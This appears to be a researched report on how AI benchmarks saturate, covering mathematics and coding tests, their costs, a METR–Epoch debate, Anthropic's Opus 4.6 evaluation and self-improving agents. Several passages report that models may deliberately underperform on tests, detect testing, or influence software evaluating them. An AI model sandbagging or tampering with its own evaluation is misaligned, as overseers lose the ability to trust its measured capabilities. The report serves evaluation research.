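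Requiring proofs in Lean makes grading reliable but may understate what models can do. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a known result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

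By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. No model that Epoch had tested was trained on data from after June, so Epoch's scores were still valid. But within two months of the launch, a quarter of the problems had become unsuitable for testing models trained after the solutions appeared.

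Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This protects against contamination, but it also removes every problem that Astra or any earlier model solved, so those models all score zero on the remaining problems. The smaller set can show that a new model has solved something new, but not how much better it is than Astra.

Human experts also have to make sure that a problem is really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

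### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so every problem is solvable and its contributor can say how long it took. In the second batch, one problem had taken about two weeks of part-time work and another several months of work by two people. *First Proof* (2026) notes that such problems take substantial human effort to produce, but the contributors had done most of that work for their own research.

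*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) took just under three months from announcement to results. The team announced the batch on 14 March, tried candidate problems on several models in late April, tested four AI systems from 28 May to 1 June, and published the results on 10 June. The April models solved none of the ten problems the team kept, but they had only 30 minutes per attempt. A month later, the four systems together produced acceptable proofs for seven of the ten.

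Most of the human work is grading. Thirty specialists met for two days to judge 39 proofs, with two or three assigned to each proof. If all of them worked both days, that is 60 person-days, or about a day and a half per proof (derived). Testing each new system would mean grading ten more proofs. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The referees reported that AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and skipped over the difficult ones.

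The third batch came out on 14 October with five systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best, a university-built harness called ProofCouncil, passed nine of ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The organisers had raised the maximum length of the human proof from 8 pages to 12, but the best system still came close to a perfect score. With only ten problems, the difference between nine and seven could easily be due to chance.

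First Proof publishes its problems and solutions with each batch, so it needs new problems every time. It also changed the scoring rules between June and October, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches. The organisers could compare future batches by running an unchanged older system on the new problems, but the referees would have to read ten extra proofs.

Testing a new system on an old batch is cheaper but less reliable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the Ansatz system fully solved nine of the second batch's problems and partly solved the tenth. The researchers turned off web search, but they graded the answers against the published solutions and referee summaries, so their result isn't directly comparable with results graded by First Proof's referees.

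Some benchmarks, such as LemmaBench and arXivMath, take their problems from recent papers to limit contamination, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). New papers supply problems continually, but each problem is safe to use only on models trained before its paper came out.

### Scores with no fixed maximum

Optimisation tasks can still rank models that already outperform people. In AlgoTune, a model tries to make existing numerical programs run faster. If one model cuts a program's running time from 10 seconds to 2, and a later model cuts it from 10 to 1, the later model has doubled the speed-up. The builder needs a working program, a way to check that the faster version's output is still correct, and a timer.

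Epoch AI lists two similar benchmarks. ALE-bench tests how well models can program engines that solve constraint problems, and PostTrainBench tests how well they can improve another AI model by training it further. Epoch writes of the PostTrainBench results that there is "no reason to stop at 51.1%", which appears to be the human baseline. PostTrainBench scores are percentages, though, so they can't go above 100%.

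Even a speed-up has a limit, because a program can only run so fast on a given machine. The test's builder usually doesn't know where that limit is. If five models all make a program about ten times as fast, they may have reached the limit, or they may all have missed the same way to make it faster.

Equal gains also don't mean equal progress, since going from eight times as fast to ten times as fast may take a major discovery or a small adjustment. Epoch faces this problem with Open Problems, where some tasks ask for a new mathematical record. It counts these tasks as solved once a model breaks the original record, because people had worked hard on that record and few have tried to beat the new one.

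A benchmark builder can get a strong human baseline without extra human work by choosing software that engineers have already spent years making faster. Adamczewski suggests the compiler for Rust, a programming language whose users complain about slow compilation. A model that made it faster would improve on the combined work of many specialists, and the faster compiler would be useful in itself.

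### Using contests that people already judge

Google tested its AI on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so it didn't have to write problems or find graders. The Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Its official judges graded the AI's solutions anonymously by the same rules as the students' work, so Google could compare its system's score directly with the students' scores. Two judges score each proof, and they refine the marking scheme as unexpected solutions come in.

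The human judges are worth having because they can catch errors that model graders miss. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on the Nemotron models that scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on the third and sixth, which are usually the hardest in the contest. Two automatic evaluations had given it credit for its proofs of both. The model graders therefore failed on the same problems as the system, and those problems matter most for measuring headroom.

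The contest takes place once a year, so a developer who releases a model in August must wait eleven months for an official result. It also leaves little room to measure improvement, since OpenAI says one of its models scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 problems.

Burnham suggests using other kinds of human judging, such as short-story contests, law reviews and peer review at academic conferences. Academic reviewers are already in short supply, so he proposes that AI companies pay them. Paying them would bring back some of the cost this approach is supposed to avoid, and the approach would still depend on finding enough specialists.

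### What AI can do for the builder

When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubled the speed of his own work on benchmarks, but he added that METR's research has found people to be bad at estimating this. Burnham thought the effect on Open Problems was moderate. Even if AI does double the speed of programming, the reduction in lead time depends on how much of the project is programming. If programming takes up half of a six-month project, doubling its speed cuts the lead time to four and a half months.

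Coming up with good ideas for tasks is harder to speed up. Burnham hasn't been impressed by the unsolved problems that models suggest, since few meet all his requirements. Adamczewski says models have poor judgment about which programs would suit MirrorCode, but they can list many candidates for him to choose from. He also says their suggestions improved while he was building it. For a benchmark of chess puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code, but Burnham had to notice that the puzzles lacked a feature he wanted. He guesses that people will be able to simply ask AI for a complete benchmark in six months to three years, probably closer to three.

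A model can set a task it can't solve, as long as something else can check the answer. The AI that translated 18 Erdős problems into Lean didn't need to know how to prove them, because Lean checks any proof. But Lean can't check whether the translation matches the original problem. If a translated statement is slightly too weak, a model may prove it without solving anything important, so Bloom still had to read all 18.

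If every other model fails a model-written question that has had no outside check, the stored answer may just be wrong, as it was for some human-written questions. Asking the model that wrote the question to check its own work doesn't settle this, and the Olympiad result suggests that other models can be fooled too.

Researchers can test automatic graders on proofs that experts have already judged, but few such proofs exist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test made from First Proof's second batch. The researchers dropped one system whose proofs had many errors and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, only three of them correct. A grader that rejected everything would be right on 13 of the 16, so the test needs many more correct proofs to show whether a grader can recognise one.

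### How the approaches compare

Rebuilding software and optimising it are the only approaches in the table that have both automatic grading and scores that stay comparable over time. Both need a precisely defined goal, so they are poor tests of work that includes deciding on the goal. The estimate for First Proof covers only the referees' meeting.

| Approach | Human work that remains | Lead time | Automatic grading | Comparable across models | Comparable across dates |
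|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Choosing programs, building the environment (hours unknown) | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fixed settings |
| Open Problems | Writing problems and verifiers (hours unknown) | Over 5 months from pilot to 50 problems | Yes | No percentage score | Only as a list of solved problems |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Choosing 68 problems, reviewing 18 translations (hours unknown) | Weeks, using existing collections | Yes | Yes | Only on problems that remain unsolved |
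| First Proof | About 60 person-days of grading, plus writing the problems | 3 months | No | Within a batch | No |
| Optimisation tasks | Setting up programs and checks (hours unknown) | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same hardware |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Official judges grade six proofs per system | Fixed annual date | No | Within a year | Roughly |
| AI-assisted writing | Finding ideas, reviewing tasks | Shorter, by an unmeasured amount | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

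## Whether builders can keep up

Benchmark builders disagree about whether they can keep up. A METR researcher argued in a personal essay in early 2026 that benchmarks will soon be unable to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch, think such pessimism goes too far. The two sides disagree partly because they want benchmarks to do different things.

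### Why a METR researcher expects benchmarks to fail

AI companies partly justify their releases by pointing to tests that a model fails. They could still do this in early 2025 because METR, the companies and academic teams had produced many harder agent tests. A year later, the best models had nearly saturated many of those too.

Builders can make harder tests, but each generation costs more. GPQA's $100,000 cost shocked many academics in 2024, and human baselines for 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost ten times as much. Some steps also have to happen in order, however much builders spend, so models may master a test before it is finished. One researcher therefore forecasts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities.

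The forecast is plausible for software work. A time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would grow to about 215 hours by mid-2027 if it doubled every four months, or about 70 hours if it doubled every seven. The suite METR used until November had no task over 30 hours.

Some 2026 benchmarks in other fields may well still have headroom in mid-2027, but headroom alone doesn't show that a model is safe. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, yet a model doesn't have to solve a famous conjecture to help someone break into a computer network. A failed test is reassuring only if its tasks are easier than the dangerous activity. As models approach the dangerous level, fewer tasks are both easy enough to be reassuring and hard enough for models to fail. Once a model is dangerous, no such tasks are left, and an accurate test will show that it is dangerous. The researcher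 also makes this last point, which holds however much builders spend.

The essay considers three substitutes for benchmarks. One is the uplift study, which measures how much AI helps people with real work. These studies take months, and METR now calls its own method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understated the effect. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. The other two substitutes are expert opinion and audits by outsiders with access to a company's internal information. Anthropic and METR have tried both.

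### Why Epoch's builders are more optimistic

On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks become more expensive as AI becomes more capable. But he thinks the results also become more valuable, because it matters more what a powerful system can and can't do. If every other benchmark were saturated, he says, being the only team with an unsaturated one would be hugely valuable. He suspects that the benefits may keep pace with the costs.

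Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. He says builders have recovered from sudden jumps in ability at least twice, after models around the level of GPT-4 mastered simple language tests and after reasoning models mastered some mathematics tests. Coding agents are the latest jump, and he expects another roughly every 18 months. The precedents are only partly reassuring, because builders could then turn to tasks that took experts a few hours, whereas many of the remaining tasks take weeks or are hard to grade.

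Burnham recommends releasing a few of the hardest tasks first and dropping the project if models solve them, to avoid spending six months on a test that is too easy. Suppose this pilot costs *p*, a full benchmark costs *F*, and a share *q* of ideas turn out hard enough. Without pilots, each successful benchmark costs *F*/*q* on average. If pilots perfectly identify which ideas are hard enough, it costs *p*/*q* + *F*. With a $50,000 pilot, a $1 million benchmark and one idea in three hard enough, pilots cut the average cost of a successful benchmark from $3 million to $1.15 million.

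Pilots can't do this perfectly, since they only test models that exist at the time. A task that every model fails in month one may be easy by month six. Pilots keep builders from spending money on tests that are already too easy, and they produce a first result sooner, but they don't shorten the work that remains after the pilot.

Adamczewski hopes that builders can speed up the rest with more people and AI. But he is unsure whether expanding a team of 20 to 50 or 100 would help as much as a few extra engineers would have helped MirrorCode.

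Burnham also argues that a benchmark is possible whenever someone wants a task done and can't get AI to do it after half a day of trying. Such tasks still existed in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

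### Where the two sides answer different questions

Burnham defends benchmarks that models solve on the day of release as a way to describe what AI can do. But scores on such a benchmark can't show which of two models is better, and they put no upper bound on the models' ability.

The METR researcher doesn't claim that AI can do everything or that builders can't make harder tests. Both sides could be right, because benchmarks could still describe and rank models after they stop being useful for ruling out danger. But they disagree about how much builders can achieve by spending more and choosing tasks cleverly. Burnham expects there will be plenty left to measure, while the researcher expects the situation to keep getting worse.

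Burnham imagines future benchmarks as more like case studies, with week-long projects in realistic settings and human judges. Builders might run a new contest every four months on things AI obviously can't do yet, so that they notice the next jump. He accepts that this will cost more and produce scores more slowly. Slower scores are fine for tracking progress, but a company that finishes a model just after one contest would have to wait months for the next or decide on the release without a score.

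METR warns that capable models may deliberately do worse on a test. An upper bound based on their scores would then be falsely reassuring, and better tasks with plenty of headroom would not fix it. AI systems can typically detect when they are being tested, and METR is studying how well they can reason about tampering with the result.

### Whether the money is there

AI companies can afford much more expensive tests than anyone has built. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of making training tasks, report a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025. Just 0.1% of that is $19 million, enough to pay the problem writers for about 50 benchmarks like FrontierMath Tier 4.

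But a budget that stays a fixed share of spending grows only as fast as spending does. The cost of timing people on longer tasks grows with the time horizon, so it rises eightfold a year if the horizon doubles every four months. The table extends the earlier estimate for 50 tasks, a six-month lead time and a year of use, on the assumption that OpenAI's research computing keeps doubling every year.

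| Project starts | OpenAI's research computing | Cost of 100 baselines | Share of computing | Time for one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | $19 billion | $11 million | 0.06% | 2.3 months |
| Spring 2027 | $38 billion | $90 million | 0.24% | 18 months |
| Spring 2028 | $76 billion | $720 million | 0.9% | 12 years |

OpenAI could still afford the project in 2028, but no one could finish a baseline in time. With a seven-month doubling time, the 2028 project would cost about $32 million, and one baseline would take just over six months. In both cases, builders would run out of time before AI companies ran out of money. Burnham's budget argument is a good response to the complaint that tests cost too much, but not to the complaint that they take too long.

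It also leaves open who pays. People can use a public benchmark without paying for it, so its builder can't easily collect the premium that Adamczewski describes. A company that funds a benchmark usually wants something in return, as OpenAI did when it funded FrontierMath and received most of the problems and solutions. Independent builders would need funding without such conditions.

METR's trouble finding researchers suggests that more money wouldn't necessarily produce more good tests. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

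### Training tasks and the supply of experts

AI companies already pay experts to write large numbers of tasks, mostly for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times inside software called an environment, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a table of revenue by region. Each task has instructions and a grader, as in an agent benchmark.

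Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. Contracts often cost six or seven figures per quarter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and rare ones cost $20,000. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks (derived), though some of the money would go to the environments. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies in this market and reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites at about $20,000 each.

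The cost of computing gives AI companies a reason to pay more for each training task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task cost $480 in computing, or $2,400 if a company reuses the task five times. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task could therefore waste much more on computing. Mechanize benefits from this argument because it sells such tasks, but the logic is sound if its cost estimates are roughly right. In that case, AI companies will often outbid benchmark builders for the best task writers.

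Whether this leaves builders with more experts or fewer depends on the kind of task. Suppliers have recruited and organised many specialists, and SemiAnalysis could buy GDPx tasks from 14 suppliers. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard and that the main bottleneck is quality control as production grows. For example, contractors may use language models to write the tasks, and reviewers have to catch this. For ordinary professional work, training demand has probably made it easier to get tasks written. It has probably also made it harder to hire people who can check them, since the few who can would also make good benchmark builders.

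The market is less likely to help with research mathematics, because only a small group of people could write Tier 4 problems, and paying more can't quickly produce more people who can. If AI companies want that group to write training problems, its members may stop writing for public benchmarks.

The tasks on sale also aren't quite suited to setting an upper bound. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Some developers will accept a few tasks that models always fail, in the hope that they become useful later, but then they need evidence that the task is possible, such as another person solving it without help. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might discard the task. Training therefore creates demand for tasks near the limit of what models can do now,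 while a test meant to last needs tasks well beyond that limit.

Keeping a test secret makes it more expensive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as the same task sold to several customers. If the usual prices are for shared tasks, an exclusive task costs $800 to $10,000, and 500 of them cost $400,000 to $5 million (derived). A builder who can't pay that may test models on tasks that the models' developers have already bought.

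One employee of a supplier estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. If spending followed the same ratio, $1 billion spent on training environments would imply $50 million to $100 million spent on benchmarks. This is a very rough guess, but it would be far more than the known cost of any public benchmark discussed so far.

Most of those tests would be private. Burnham assumes that AI companies have well-funded internal test suites and don't depend on benchmarks from "little shops like us". Such tests may help a company decide what to train next, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks, run other companies' models on them or check for mistakes. Outsiders benefit only if the company publishes the results or lets an auditor in. A company's models may still saturate its private tests.

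### What Anthropic did when its tests ran out

Anthropic's policy when it released Claude Opus 4.6 required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built its own research tasks to rule out that ability, but Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds on most of them. One task was to speed up low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one.

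A few tests were still hard for the model. When it wrote a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex test cases, short of the 90% threshold. But Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably stop using them. It also could no longer use its current cybersecurity benchmarks to track progress.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and a better harness. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported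 that none of the 16 now believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this evidence. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who saw a 45% risk would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. Staff learned from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule out the higher risk level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers. Only people with worrying answers got a follow-up, and one of the five never directly answered the question. Based on its own studies of software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

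Some of the survey's other results support that doubt. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs could explain part of that range, but some of it may well be error. Their descriptions of the model's weaknesses are more useful, because future benchmarks could try to measure those weaknesses. They said it struggled to manage week-long tasks, revise plans when it learned something new and keep track of large codebases.

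METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't enough to show this. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. The evidence from use came only after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release it, although it can confirm that the decision turned out well.

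The review also shows the limits of outside audits. METR started it in March, a month after the release, and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. METR saw confidential material that other outsiders can't check. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. For future reviews, METR wants to allow redactions but not vetoes.

Anthropic also acknowledged that, under time pressure, its staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous aims of its own. But a model that did have such aims could influence its own test. AI assistance is also one of Epoch's main hopes for building benchmarks faster, but it may make the results less independent.

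Partly because of these difficulties, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report examines how a model with harmful aims could do damage and which safeguards would limit that damage. The report can be useful even when nobody can prove that the model falls below a threshold, so it reduces the need for an upper bound.

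### What a saturated target does to self-improving agents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving coding system described earlier, the benchmark score helps decide which agents produce new versions. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The system changes the agent's tools and working methods without retraining the underlying language model. For example, it can add a more precise file editor or have the agent make several attempts and choose the best.

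Comparison runs suggest that the system's self-modification and its archive of agents both matter. The full system's best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench. The best score was 39% when the original agent made all the changes, and 23% when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. The gains carried over to another coding benchmark, Polyglot, where the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. So while SWE-bench still left room for improvement, a higher score on it did reflect better coding more generally.

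Each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few offspring. The table compares two agents that are eight points apart and have the same number of offspring.

| Scores | First factor for each | Advantage of the better agent |
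|---|---|---|
| 20% and 28% | 0.047 and 0.100 | 2.1 times as likely |
| 50% and 58% | 0.500 and 0.690 | 1.4 times as likely |
| 90% and 98% | 0.982 and 0.992 | 1.01 times as likely |

Near the top of the scale, an eight-point lead barely affects selection, while a single offspring halves an agent's selection weight. The system would therefore choose parents almost entirely by how few offspring they have. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent, because only agents scoring below 100% are eligible.

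A developer could partly fix this by moving the midpoint from 50% to, say, 95% and making the curve steeper, but the scores would still be too noisy. Most agents take at most 60 tasks, so two agents near 95% would have to differ by about eight points for the gap to be statistically significant, and an agent at 95% can gain only five. The system would also have little to learn from, because a language model proposes each change after reading the record of a task the agent failed, and a saturated benchmark has few of those. Many of the remaining failures may come from faulty tasks.

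Switching to a harder benchmark makes differences between agents measurable again, but it costs more. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At the price of running Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPx, testing one agent on 60 tasks would cost about $3,100, and testing 80 agents would cost almost $250,000. To save money, the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a language model to compare agents in pairs, then spends the benchmark budget on the most promising ones. It still treats the full benchmark as the reliable measure.

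Even an unsaturated score may not measure what matters most for self-improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that an agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform. Checking the descendants takes many more runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether an improved agent was better than the original at driving further improvement. Three runs per agent gave an inconclusive result, and the researchers called stronger conclusions "prohibitively costly" because they would need more runs and tests on outside benchmarks.

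Agents can make some progress without seeing any benchmark results. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a system with the general goal of improving its knowledge raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 82% to 88%. One with the goal of improving as an agent went from 12.4% to 14.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With benchmark feedback, the system reached 18.0% on Terminal-Bench but fell to 65.6% on SimpleQA, which suggests that feedback can improve some skills at the expense of others. The researchers could measure these gains only because the benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

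Another response is to improve the evaluator along with the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that the quality of a self-improving system's evaluator limits what the system can achieve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, partly because a fixed benchmark can saturate. It accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers from an independent source. This prevents agents and evaluators from drifting away from reality together, but someone still has to supply those answers.

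*EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests whether agents can build evaluators. Each agent gets a fixed budget to produce an evaluator that scores and ranks models as an established benchmark does. No agent built the best evaluator in every field. Even a perfect result would only show that AI can reproduce the rankings of existing tests. A self-improving system that has saturated those tests needs an evaluator that can rank even better agents.
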